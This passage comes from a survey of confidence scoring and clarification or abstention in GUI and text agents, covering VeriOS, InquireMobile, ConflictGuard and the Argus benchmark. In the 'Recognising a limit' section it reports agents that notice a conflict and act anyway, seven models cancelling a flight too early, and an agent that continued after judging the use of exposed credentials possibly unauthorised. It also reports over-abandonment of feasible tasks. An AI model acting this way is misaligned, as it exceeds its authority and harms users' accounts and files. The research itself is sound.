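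How often this makes sampling fail depends on the model. Kumar and colleagues found that agreement among sampled clicks was no better than chance at detecting Qwen2.5-VL-72B's errors on ScreenSpot-Pro. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score may be less informative for highly deterministic models. In their tests, the score's AUROC for Holo1.5-3B fell from 0.806 to 0.682 when they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes the samples less varied.

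Training can further reduce the variety among a model's samples. Du and colleagues also reward a model for matching the consensus of its own samples, which improves accuracy and makes its clicks more concentrated. The remaining errors would probably be more concentrated too, and so harder to detect from disagreement between samples.

One option is to vary the screenshot instead of the model's random choices. BAMI hides random parts of the image, collects repeated predictions and maps where they fall. If the model's top choice is covered, its second choice may appear, and a click that moves easily deserves less trust. BAMI uses the maps to diagnose errors, so their value as a confidence score remains to be tested. Another option is to use the model's internal activations, which may reveal a bias that doesn't show in the clicks. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on the same Qwen2.5-VL-72B clicks,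 a small classifier that read these activations reached an AUROC of 0.889. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, as PACE does, and a set of clicks already marked right or wrong.

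## The case for recognising when to ask or stop without a score

HyperClick, SafeGround and PACE all estimate whether a click will land on the right target. These estimates are little help when the agent has picked the wrong target because the request was unclear. If users ask for "a shirt" and the shop sells it in blue and white, the agent can hit the "Buy" button under the blue one almost every time and still get the wrong colour for about half of them. Some researchers conclude that agents should learn to recognise unclear, impossible and risky requests, and then ask or stop.

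A single confidence number cannot show which kind of problem the agent has. Let r be the chance that the agent has understood the request, and p the chance that its click does what it is meant to do. If a misunderstood request always leads to a wrong action, the chance of a correct action is r × p. The shirt buyer might have r = 0.5 and p = 0.98, while an agent looking for a tiny icon on a clear instruction might have r = 0.98 and p = 0.5. Both have a 49% chance of being right, which is low enough that neither should go ahead, but the shirt buyer should ask its user and the other agent should look more closely at the screen.

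Skill at operating an interface does not make up for missing information. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a test of phone GUI agents, the agent AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none of those with ambiguous ones. Fairy, a weaker agent that can ask the user questions, completed 26.2% of the tasks with incomplete instructions. In *MobileWorld* (2025), another phone benchmark, 22.4% of tasks require the agent to talk to a simulated user. The designers chose that share, so it is not an estimate of how often real requests are unclear.

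### VeriOS: naming the situation before acting

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, sort the screens a GUI agent meets into five types. Two kinds of trouble come from the user, whose instruction may leave out a detail or fit several options. Two come from the device, which may show an anomaly such as a pop-up or ask for a sensitive action such as sharing a location. Everything else is normal. The agent then works as follows:

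1. It reads the instruction and the screenshot, and writes the type of situation and an action.
2. If the situation is normal, the action goes ahead.
3. Otherwise the action must be ASK, with a question for the user.
4. The user answers, and the model runs again with the question and the answer added to its input. This time it must choose an ordinary action, so it cannot keep asking.

The team collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites, about 60% of them showing a problem. They split each training example in two. In the first half, the model learns to identify the situation type and ask a question based on the screen. In the second, it learns to choose an action based on the screen, the question and the answer. After supervised training on both halves, they applied GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in HyperClick. Half the reward is for naming the situation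 and asking the annotated question, and half is for the action.

The table compares the 32-billion-parameter VeriOS agent with the model it started from. The published percentages imply the number of test screens of each type.

| Situation | Test screens | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | VeriOS-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 14 | 14.29% | 73.21% |
| Multiple choices | 42 | 9.52% | 47.62% |
| Environmental anomaly | 22 | 36.36% | 84.09% |
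| Sensitive action | 27 | 77.78% | 94.12% |
| Normal | 82 | 60.98% | 70.12% |

VeriOS did much better on the troubled screens without getting worse on the normal ones, but the overall gain is smaller than the paper reports. The paper gives VeriOS-32B a total of 73.83%, against 54.01% for the best untrained model, but the rows above that total average only 70.4%. The same calculation reproduces the published total of 68.98% for the version without GRPO, so most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning is probably a mistake in the totals. The untrained models also had no human answers to work with. In the paper's illustration, the user's answer is to click "CLOSE", which leaves the agent little to work out.

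The 7-billion-parameter version identified the situation correctly on 80.21% of screens before GRPO. Untrained models scored between 46.52% and 60.96%, and calling every screen normal would score about 44%. This accuracy doesn't measure how often the agent asks needlessly, because an agent that mistakes missing information for multiple choices is marked wrong but still asks a question. *ColorAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.98% on the same benchmark for a phone agent that queries its user. That matches VeriOS-32B without GRPO to two decimal places, so it may well be the same model rather than independent confirmation.

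Wu and colleagues object that agents like OS-Kairos, which interrupt the task when their confidence is low, give the user no explanation and leave them to operate the phone. A VeriOS user only has to answer a question, which should lower h, the burden of asking.

### InquireMobile: rewarding a well-timed question

In *InquireMobile*, Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a small, three-billion-parameter phone GUI agent that can ask for help as one of its nine actions. From 80,345 screenshots of ordinary phone use, annotators picked 975 where a person should step in, such as login pages, payments and confusing pop-ups. The team added 3,000 ordinary screens so the agent would also learn when to carry on.

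Supervised training was followed by GRPO, with a reward for the right format, the right type of action and the right details. The reward checks clicks against the target's box, as HyperClick's reward does, and scores a question by how closely its wording matches the annotated question.

The agent asked an appropriate question at the right time in 52.6% of 190 test tasks, compared with 5.8% for the best baseline. Supervised training alone reached 27.9%, and reinforcement learning alone 5.3%. Ai and colleagues looked through the runs and found that the agent with only supervised training often asked for confirmation when the user wanted it to proceed. They credit reinforcement learning with reducing this. The test can't really confirm it, because every task was written to need a question.

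Asking better questions barely helped the agent complete tasks. It completed 7.9% of them, about 15 of 190, while the best baseline completed about 12. About 200 members of the public rated it only 2.25 out of 5, though that was the highest rating of any system tested. The agent often clicked the wrong thing, and asking the user questions doesn't fix that problem.

The reward also sets an implicit threshold for asking. Let q be the chance that annotators would want a question on the current screen. If a good question and a good action get the same reward, asking has the higher expected reward when q is above 50%, whether the screen shows a font menu or a bank transfer. Under the cost rule, the agent would ask far more readily before the transfer. An agent trained on this reward will be more cautious about payments only if the annotators marked payment screens as needing a question.

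### ConflictGuard: stopping when the instruction cannot be right

Sometimes the agent should give up on the instruction and report why. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictGUI, a benchmark of such cases. Some instructions contradict themselves, such as one to click the delete button to save a file, and others contradict the screen, such as one to click the red button when every button is blue. Language models wrote these by altering workable instructions from existing phone datasets, and people checked the results. The test set has 1,800 workable instructions, 822 that contradict themselves and 874 that contradict the screen.

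The agents mostly kept acting when an instruction contradicted itself or the screen. GPT-5 took the right step on 76.22% of the workable instructions, but stopped on only 4.38% of the self-contradictory ones and 1.14% of those that contradicted the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on self-contradictory instructions, stopping on 31.46%. A prompt telling the agent to check the instruction first raised GPT-5's stopping rate to about 50% on both kinds of conflict, without reducing its accuracy on workable instructions. So GPT-5 could detect many of the conflicts but didn't check for them unless prompted.

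The same prompt did almost nothing for UI-Venus, an agent trained specifically for GUI work. Huang and colleagues therefore added a method that acts on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it runs:

1. They ran 300 matched pairs of workable and conflicting instructions for each kind of conflict, and found the main direction in which the activations differed.
2. They made the model write a "terminate" action and then a click for the same screen. The difference in activations gave a direction v that pushes the model towards stopping.
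3. In use, a program measures how closely the current activations point along each conflict direction. If either similarity passes its threshold, the program adds αv to the activations of several layers, where α sets the strength of the push.

ConflictGuard combines this with the prompt. It needs no retraining but needs access to the model's internals, so the team tried it on five open models. The middle column averages their published results for the prompt alone.

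| Average of five open GUI agents | No help | Checking prompt | ConflictGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped on conflicting instructions | 6.91% | 28.2% | 58.63% |
| Right step on workable instructions | 75.77% | 74.8% | 73.15% |

A loss of 2.6 points on normal steps is modest, but it adds up over a long task. The threshold is essential because UI-TARS-1.5's success on workable instructions fell from 76.80% to 29.20% when the team pushed the model towards stopping on every screen. In 50 longer tasks where the conflict appeared only after several steps, Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% of them without help, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard.

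ConflictGUI may be too strict about what counts as a failure. If a user tells an assistant to tap the back arrow to reply to an email, a helpful assistant might just tap "Reply", which is scored as wrong. Tapping "Reply" would be wrong if the user really wanted to go back, so the best response is often to ask the user, but the benchmark has no action for that.

### Separating doubt about the action from doubt about the request

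VeriOS and ConflictGuard do not show how sure the agent is that something is wrong. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asks the agent for two numbers. The study uses text agents, so it does not test clicking on screenshots.

At each step, the model first rates its request uncertainty u. The prompt defines 0 as a fully specified goal, 0.5 as a goal that leaves open at least one choice where the user probably has a preference, and 1 as a goal missing critical details. The model explains this rating, chooses an action and then gives its confidence c that the action brings the task closer to completion. If u is 0.5 or more, the action must be a request for clarification. Both numbers and their explanations stay in the history for later steps.

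Matsnev tested five language models in a simulated shop and a simulated household, after removing details such as a product's colour from half of the tasks. The test measured F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of unclear tasks on which it asked. Averaged over the models, F1 in the household was 0.68 with two numbers and 0.39 with a single confidence score. In the shop, it was 0.46 with two numbers and 0.18 with a single score.

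These gains are less impressive given that an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the tasks are unclear. Accuracy is a fairer measure here, since always asking scores only 50%. The two-number agent's accuracy averaged 68% in the household but 49% in the shop, no better than chance. Only one of the five models, GLM-4.7, clearly beat chance in the shop, at 72%. The two-number prompt also explains in detail what an unclear goal looks like and when to ask, so the separation may not explain all of the gains.

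The action confidence c was useful for ranking attempts but far too high. For GPT-5.1, the expected calibration error in forecasting whole-task success ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the methods and test environments, and confidence consistently exceeded the success rate. Matsnev concludes that the scores can rank attempts but cannot serve as probabilities without correction. The ranking also failed in places, such as on simulated websites, where the final confidence of the single-score version had an AUROC of 0.424, worse than chance.

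Asking for more self-assessment may also slightly reduce the agent's task success. Average success was 28.6% with one score, 27.8% when the agent could also see its past scores, and 27.0% with both numbers. Matsnev attributes the drop to the model spending its limited reasoning on whether the goal is clear.

### Recognising a limit and acting on it

An agent that recognises a problem may still go ahead. Huang and colleagues found that some GUI agents mentioned a conflict in their reasoning and then clicked anyway. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine frontier models on 90 computer-use tasks and lists the same disconnect between thought and action as a failure mode. It also found that prompting helped only to a limited extent.

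The best measurement of the gap between recognising a problem and stopping comes from text agents. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave GPT-5.5 64 command-line tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84.4%), but it also formally abandoned the task for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26 (40.6%). Some of the difference comes from strict scoring, so not all of the other 28 cases were reckless. The paper also cites OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

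In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as text agents with tools on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, and the agent should complete one and either decline the other or ask about it. Models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should do and held back on 59.1% of those they shouldn't. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

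Models were also barely more careful when an action would change something, although the cost rule requires more caution as L rises. They declined 63.0% of the problem tasks that involved changes such as sending or deleting, and 62.0% of those that only asked for information.

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked text agents which tools a task required, then checked which ones they used. On tasks that needed no tool, GPT-5 scored 94.22% when asked but 58.54% in practice, so it used tools it had judged unnecessary. GPT-4o scored 24.37% when asked and 46.48% in practice. A model's answers about its limits are therefore an unreliable guide to its behaviour, which can be better or worse than the answers suggest.

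An agent can complete a task without asking a question it should have asked. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined successful runs by computer-use agents on tasks that called for a clarifying question. For three of the models, 55 of 64 successes came without the agent resolving which item the user meant, so the agents had guessed correctly by luck. *iPrefBench* (2026), a phone benchmark, separates details an agent could find in the user's history from those only the user knows. The best agent asked for only 44.3% of the details that only the user knew.

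Closing the gap without making the agent give up too readily is difficult. Chen and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite the harness, meaning the prompts and control code around the model. When the program optimised only for correct abandonment, the rate of correct abandonment rose from 45.3% to 93.8% on the command-line tasks used for the search. In a parallel experiment with online-retail tasks, that rate stayed at 25.0% on new tasks, and success on feasible ones fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. Also rewarding success on feasible tasks avoided that loss, but the agent correctly abandoned only two more of the 32 new blocked tasks.

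### Where the two views part

Both sides use thresholds. ConflictGuard compares a similarity with a cut-off, Matsnev's agent asks when u reaches 0.5, and InquireMobile's reward implicitly sets a cut-off. They disagree mostly about what the estimate should describe and who supplies the right answers. A program can check whether a click landed in a box, but people have to decide whether a request was unclear, and they may disagree.

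A list of situations also misses ordinary mistakes. VeriOS-32B got about 30% of the normal screens wrong, and by the counts above these make up about 44% of its remaining errors. It is designed not to ask on such screens, so a click score is the only one of these tools that could catch them. But a click score gives no warning about an accurate tap on "Pay" that the user never wanted. OS-Kairos partly covers both kinds of error, because its critic scored whole actions against the goal and its training tasks included unclear instructions, but the user can't tell from its single score what is wrong.

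One system could use both. It would first judge whether the request is clear, possible and safe, and ask or stop if not. Otherwise it would check a score such as PACE, and look again or sample more clicks before asking the user. The type of situation could also set the stakes, with a "sensitive action" label raising L and therefore the confidence required. Matsnev's agent is close to this, except that only the request number can trigger a question. The main drawback would be extra interruptions. If each check raised a needless question on 10% of steps, independently of the other, the user would face at least one on 19% of steps.

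Agents don't always act on what they know, which is a reason to let a program enforce the decision to ask or stop. In an extra test by Chen and colleagues, the harness itself abandoned tasks based on the state of the environment, and did so validly in 53 of the 64 blocked cases. The researchers gave the agent no credit for these, which is right for a measure of self-awareness, but a user whose files are at stake would probably not mind which component stopped the job.

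## Whether an estimate holds for other models, tasks and interfaces

HyperClick, SafeGround and PACE were each tested on a few agents, and a developer will usually have a different one. The published results help that developer only if a method that worked for one agent on one kind of screen also works for other agents and screens. Kumar and colleagues built the Argus benchmark to test this, comparing 27 confidence methods on four open models and eight of those methods on three commercial ones.

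### What Argus compares

Argus scores a single click by whether it lands inside the target's box. The four open models it tests are two general vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and two that specialise in GUI work, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B. It tests each one on ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro and two sets of desktop tasks, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision, which gives 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

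For each screen, Kumar and colleagues recorded the greedy click, five sampled clicks, three clicks for reworded instructions and three for altered copies of the screenshot. They computed every score from these records and from the model's internals. Some methods must learn from clicks with known outcomes, so they used a fifth of the clicks in each setting for that and the rest for testing.

The 27 methods fall into seven families. The last two columns give the ScreenSpot-Pro AUROC of the best method in each family. The best methods were chosen after the results were known, so the figures slightly overstate how well every family performs.

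| Family (number of methods) | What the score uses | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (5) | How likely the model found the tokens it wrote | 0.780 | 0.804 |
| Sampling (6) | How well the five sampled clicks agree with each other | 0.814 | 0.505 |
| Hybrid (3) | How many sampled clicks land near the greedy one, sometimes combined with token probabilities | 0.837 | 0.741 |
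| Attention (3) | Token probabilities, with doubt about earlier tokens passed on to the later tokens that draw on them | 0.812 | 0.806 |
| Hidden states (5) | How the activations in the model's last layer compare with those from clicks of known outcome | 0.877 | 0.889 |
| Stated confidence (3) | The model's own rating, or its probability of "True" when shown its click | 0.582 | 0.654 |
| Altered inputs (2) | Whether rewording the instruction or degrading the image moves the click | 0.767 | 0.735 |

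Argus leaves out methods that require special training, so none of its 27 scores is HyperClick-style. SafeGround appears only in an appendix, because five samples are too few for it. The benchmark therefore mainly tests computed confidence, along with the ratings that agents give without being trained to rate themselves.

### What carries over between open models

Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC in each setting and measured how far the rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.705 over the 120 pairs of settings. It averaged 0.79 for the same model on different datasets and 0.69 for different models on the same dataset. A developer who has found a good method for an agent can probably keep it when the screens change, but should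 check it again after changing the agent.

The 0.705 probably overstates how useful the rankings are. Two of the token-probability methods always produce the same order, and a few methods do badly nearly everywhere, so part of the agreement is only about which methods to avoid. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the eight methods that also work on commercial models, the average correlation between open models on the same dataset fell from 0.69 to 0.62.

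Even with an average this high, the score can fail on a particular dataset, as in the near-chance result for Qwen2.5-VL-72B's sampled clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro. The same score had an AUROC of 0.776 on OSWorld-G and 0.753 on UI-Vision, so tests on those two datasets would not have revealed the failure. The smaller Qwen model reached 0.817 on ScreenSpot-Pro with the same method. The larger model's weights were compressed to four bits, so its size may not be the cause.

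Methods that read hidden states scored highest in 13 of the 16 settings. One of them, a small classifier called SAPLMA, had an AUROC between 0.762 and 0.889 across the settings. When all five hidden-state methods are averaged, however, the family comes first in only one setting. The simplest of the five measures how far the current activations lie from those of known correct clicks, and it scored between 0.386 and 0.581. Subtracting a general background distance, which corrects for activations that are unusual for reasons unrelated to the click, raised its AUROC in every setting.

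This steadiness also shows only a limited kind of transfer, because the classifier was retrained in every setting, using clicks by the same model on the same dataset. The training method carried over, and a developer using it needs access to the model's activations and a few hundred labelled clicks. Argus does not test whether a classifier trained on one dataset works on another, although Kumar and colleagues have released what someone would need to try it.

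### Stated confidence in specialised agents

Stated confidence separated correct from incorrect actions less well in the two GUI specialists than in the two general models on all four datasets. The specialists' AUROC was 0.037 lower on average, and the general models' was not far above chance. For the rating an agent gives along with its click, the average AUROC was 0.597 in the general models and 0.539 in the specialists.

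The cleanest comparison is between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which has the same underlying architecture but was also trained for GUI work. The probability of "True" scored 0.13 to 0.22 lower for UI-TARS on every dataset, so GUI training seems to have made it a worse estimate of correctness. The rating that the model gives in a separate second step scored 0.02 to 0.16 higher for UI-TARS, but on ScreenSpot-Pro it only rose from 0.431, which is worse than chance, to about 0.505, which is close to chance.

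This is consistent with the complaint that training a model to click doesn't teach it to judge its clicks. It does not show that clicking skill and self-assessment conflict, because the specialists' hidden states still contained much information about errors. On ScreenSpot-Pro, SAPLMA, which predicts errors from hidden states, scored 0.877 on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, while the agent's own ratings scored at most 0.582.

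### Commercial models

Argus uses GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the eight methods that need only a model's text answers. The table shows two of these methods and how often each model hit the target. "Agreement" is the share of the five sampled clicks that land within 50 pixels of the greedy click.

| Model and dataset | Clicks correct | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of agreement |
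|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-v2 | 87.0% | 0.556 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-Pro | 36.7% | 0.711 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.4, OSWorld-G | 66.7% | 0.703 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4, UI-Vision | 48.5% | 0.723 | 0.715 |
| Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-v2 | 45.2% | 0.524 | 0.508 |
| Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-Pro | 34.1% | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld-G | 36.3% | 0.478 | 0.616 |
| Sonnet 4.6, UI-Vision | 36.9% | 0.516 | 0.651 |
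| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-v2 | 44.7% | 0.966 | 0.596 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-Pro | 31.3% | 0.817 | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OSWorld-G | 31.1% | 0.880 | 0.659 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, UI-Vision | 44.4% | 0.636 | 0.791 |

Of the eight methods, a form of stated confidence ranked first in six of the 12 settings and agreement ranked first in the other six. Asking for the rating in a separate step, rather than with the click, raised AUROC in seven settings and lowered it in five. Neither result gives developers a rule they could apply to a new model.

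Kumar and colleagues ranked eight methods by AUROC on each commercial model and compared each ranking with the one for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the same dataset. The average correlation was 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.37. Individual correlations ranged from −0.76 for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-G to 0.88 for Sonnet 4.6 on UI-Vision. Some of this spread is noise, because many of the eight methods were nearly tied and a few small changes in AUROC can completely reorder a ranking. But the commercial models' rankings also agreed poorly with each other, with an average correlation of 0.127, so the difference between open and commercial models does not fully explain the disagreement.

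The low hit rates are a reason for caution about all of these numbers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a far weaker model, hit 88.3% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2, about twice the rate of Sonnet or Gemini. Argus gave each model one attempt without tools, and GPT-5.4 hit 36.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 85.4% when it can crop and zoom. Anthropic's service also shrinks large screenshots, and Sonnet sometimes answered in pixels when the prompt asked for fractions of the screen. If a program misreads where a model meant to click, the model may be confident for good reason and still be marked wrong.

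All three models now have successors. *PointerBench* (2026), a newer grounding test that lets models reason before they click, reports success rates of 83.2% for Claude Fable 5, 77.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's figure is far above its best in Argus. The tests differ, but the gap suggests that Argus tested these models under unfavourable conditions. Higher accuracy doesn't show whether the models give lower ratings to the clicks that still miss.

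How well a model judges its answers to text questions is a poor guide to how well it judges its clicks. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test for language models, Sonnet 4.6 answered 69% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.096 and a Brier score of 0.145. Giving 69% to every answer would have produced a Brier score of 0.214, so Sonnet's ratings clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On three of the four click datasets, its ratings were close to chance at separating correct clicks from incorrect ones.

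GPT-5.6 Sol has the opposite problem on text. In the question-answering tests in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it rated its confidence at 90 or more on 123 answers in the standard condition. Those ratings averaged 98.5, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. With the evidence buried, it rated 118 answers at 90 or more, and 81.4% of them were right. It rated only five answers lower, one of which was right. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. An agent that rated its actions the way Sol rated these answers would rarely fall below a confidence threshold, whatever it clicked on.

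### Gemini's zeros and ones

Gemini's AUROC of 0.966 on ScreenSpot-v2 is the highest in the commercial comparison. Taken alone, it would be a strong argument for asking the model how confident it is. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues break down the ratings behind this result as risk scores, where 1 means the lowest possible confidence. Of the 273 clicks with a score, 148 had a risk of 1.000, and only 2.0% of those were correct. The other 125 had an average risk of 0.059, and 95.2% of them were correct.

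These two clusters account for the whole result. Treating the rating as a yes or no gives an AUROC of about 0.97, so finer differences between ratings add nothing. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the ratings are informative and the high AUROC is not an artefact.

Another reading is possible, because Gemini apparently rated its click as certainly wrong on more than half the screens of an easy dataset, and those clicks were nearly always wrong. A model that could detect its errors this well might be expected to click somewhere else. Agreement among its sampled clicks barely distinguished correct clicks from wrong ones (0.596), although a model that cannot find the target will often click in different places.

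According to the notes on the experimental set-up, Gemini left out its confidence on about half of all calls. On about 10% of the calls with a click, it mixed two coordinate systems, so the program rejected the answer. If the scoring gave maximum risk to answers without a usable rating, the two clusters would mostly separate well-formed answers from malformed ones. The appendix says that missing ratings were recorded as missing, which counts against this explanation unless a later step filled them in. The raw answers are public, so anyone could check. If formatting is the cause, the signal is real but nearly useless, because a program can detect a malformed answer without asking the model for its confidence.

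Format errors can cause most of the failures on a click test. In *PointerBench*, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max score 3.1% and 2.8%, mostly because they use the wrong coordinate system.

Most of the apparent advantage of commercial models comes from Gemini's ratings. The average AUROC of ratings given with the click is 0.684 for the three commercial models and 0.597 for the two general open ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect greater capability or better self-knowledge. Without Gemini, the commercial average falls to 0.613.

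### Drawing a circle around the click

Argus also tests whether a confidence score can say how far off a click might be. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Take held-out clicks and measure the distance from each one to the centre of its target.
2. Find the distance that 90% of them do not exceed.
3. Draw a circle with that radius around every new click.

If new clicks resemble the held-out clicks, about 90% of the circles should contain the centre of the target. Kumar and colleagues call this share the coverage. A program could then hold back a click if its circle also includes a "Delete" button. A second version gives clicks with lower confidence scores larger circles.

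On the open models, both the fixed and the confidence-adjusted circles came within about a percentage point of the intended coverage, but they were very large. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the fixed radius was between 833 and 1,547 pixels. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, adjusting it to the confidence score cut the typical radius from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels. On a 4K display, a circle with a 1,076-pixel radius in the middle of the screen would reach almost from top to bottom and cover 44% of the area. On ScreenSpot-v2, the fixed radius was between 132 and 269 pixels, still wider than most buttons.

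An uncertainty score with a high AUROC can separate right clicks from wrong ones without indicating how far the wrong ones missed. For example, an agent could have the same high doubt about two wrong clicks, one 30 pixels from its target and the other 900. The score could still rank every wrong click as more doubtful than every right one, but no single radius would suit both misses. In 14 of the 16 open settings, the method that best detected wrong clicks was not the one that best ranked them by how far they missed.

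Coverage can also fall short for reasons unrelated to the score. Gemini's stated confidence ranked its ScreenSpot-Pro clicks well, with an AUROC of up to 0.856, but its fixed circles, which don't depend on the score, had 88.4% coverage instead of 90%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a mismatch between the held-out clicks and the later ones. A small sample could have the same effect, because they use the plain 90th percentile of the held-out distances, which tends to be slightly too low when there are few clicks. With 60 held-out clicks, coverage would average about 88.7%.

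### Whether the rating depends on what the model did

An agent can have well-calibrated confidence without examining its own clicks if it learns to recognise hard screens. For example, an agent that hits the target on 95 of 100 easy screens and 25 of 100 hard ones could report 95% confidence on every easy screen and 25% on every hard one, wherever it clicks. Its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.86, both better than most methods in this field achieve, but its confidence would not help distinguish correct clicks from wrong ones among the hard screens.

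Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, looked for this kind of blindness in vision-language models. They tested question answering, mostly mathematics problems with pictures, not clicking. Their main models were Qwen3-VL-4B and VL-Calibration, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning to make its stated confidence more accurate. Both models describe the image, reason about it, answer, and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. VL-Calibration rates its confidence in its perception and its reasoning separately.

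In one experiment, the researchers replaced one part of this output with a different version, kept the image the same, and had the model rate its confidence again. They compared the model's probabilities for the 11 possible ratings before and after the swap, using a measure of difference that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The table shows how often the difference was 0.1 or less across four mathematics benchmarks.

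| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The model's confidence usually stayed about the same even when the answer it was rating had changed, and this happened more often after calibration training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to VL-Calibration. Yang and colleagues average the changes in its two ratings, but a new description of the image need only affect the perception rating, in which case averaging would halve the measured change. It is also reasonable for a model that can still see the image to give little weight to a different description of it, though less reasonable for it to ignore a different answer.

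Their second experiment hid a growing share of the model's own output before the model rated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as the hidden share rose to 75%, then went back up when all of the output was hidden. The calibrated model's average confidence was a little higher with all of its output hidden than with none hidden.

When the original model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence just before and just after differed by no more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 78.5% of cases. VL-Calibration's confidence stayed within that range in 49.0% of cases. Neither model became systematically less confident after such phrases.

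VL-Calibration's training improved the usual measures, lowering average ECE over ten benchmarks from 0.432 to 0.116 and raising AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764. Yang and colleagues also built pairs of outputs that differ in one deliberate error and measured how much more confidence the model gave to the correct one. That margin was 0.059 before training and 0.053 after. Most likely, the model learned which questions it tends to get wrong but did not get better at detecting an error in a particular answer.

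The models in this study are small, and the detailed results concern one calibration method, so they don't show that every trained rating behaves this way. HyperClick's ratings changed when Zhang and colleagues inserted different positions into its answer, which is some evidence that those ratings depend on the answer. A click is also much shorter than a chain of mathematical reasoning, so there is less for the model to ignore. But the check used selected examples, and HyperClick's ECE and AUROC could not reveal whether its ratings ignored the answer.

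A confidence rating that tracks only the difficulty of the screen would still help an agent decide whether to ask the user, but it would not help the agent choose between two candidate clicks or notice that it had typed a wrong digit in a coordinate.

### Mobile-Aptus on unfamiliar phone tasks

OS-Kairos and Mobile-Aptus learned to rate their actions from marks on one set of phone tasks. Wu and colleagues tested both agents, without further training, on AITZ, a larger collection of phone tasks that includes web shopping and installing apps. OS-Kairos asked for help 6.42 times per episode and Mobile-Aptus 5.18 times. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Mobile-Aptus copes better with new interfaces, and attribute OS-Kairos's many requests to overconfidence. They must have meant underconfidence, since an agent that asks too often is underrating its own actions.

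The only results reported for this test are request counts, which are consistent with either good or poor judgement. OS-Atlas, the agent both systems are built on, gets only 33.66% of AITZ steps right on its own. AITZ's recordings average 7.4 screens, so at that accuracy an agent would get about 4.9 steps wrong in a typical task. If Mobile-Aptus placed its 5.18 requests perfectly, it would ask at every one of those steps and make no mistakes. If both systems asked at random, Mobile-Aptus would make fewer requests than OS-Kairos but carry out more wrong actions, about 1.5 per task compared with 0.7.

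The results after training on AITZ make the favourable reading less likely. OS-Kairos asked for help 5.78 times per episode and Mobile-Aptus 5.42 times. An agent on unfamiliar screens should expect to make more errors and so ask more often. OS-Kairos did, but Mobile-Aptus asked less often than it had after training on the tasks used in the test. This fits the earlier signs that preference fine-tuning made Mobile-Aptus more likely to act without asking. Request precision and step success from the same test would show whether it did.

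### What this implies for each view

The case for computed confidence is strongest for developers who can access the model's hidden states. A small classifier on those states worked in all 16 open settings, while sampling failed without warning in one of them. Developers who use a commercial service have no such default method. Kumar and colleagues advise them to compare the available methods on their own model and screens, and *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* recommends recomputing the calibration data when conditions change.

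The more accurate an agent is, the more labelled clicks it takes to find out which confidence score works for it. If an agent misses 7% of its clicks, 200 labelled clicks contain about 14 mistakes, and the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.75 is more than 0.1 either way. This is too wide to tell most of the methods in the table apart.

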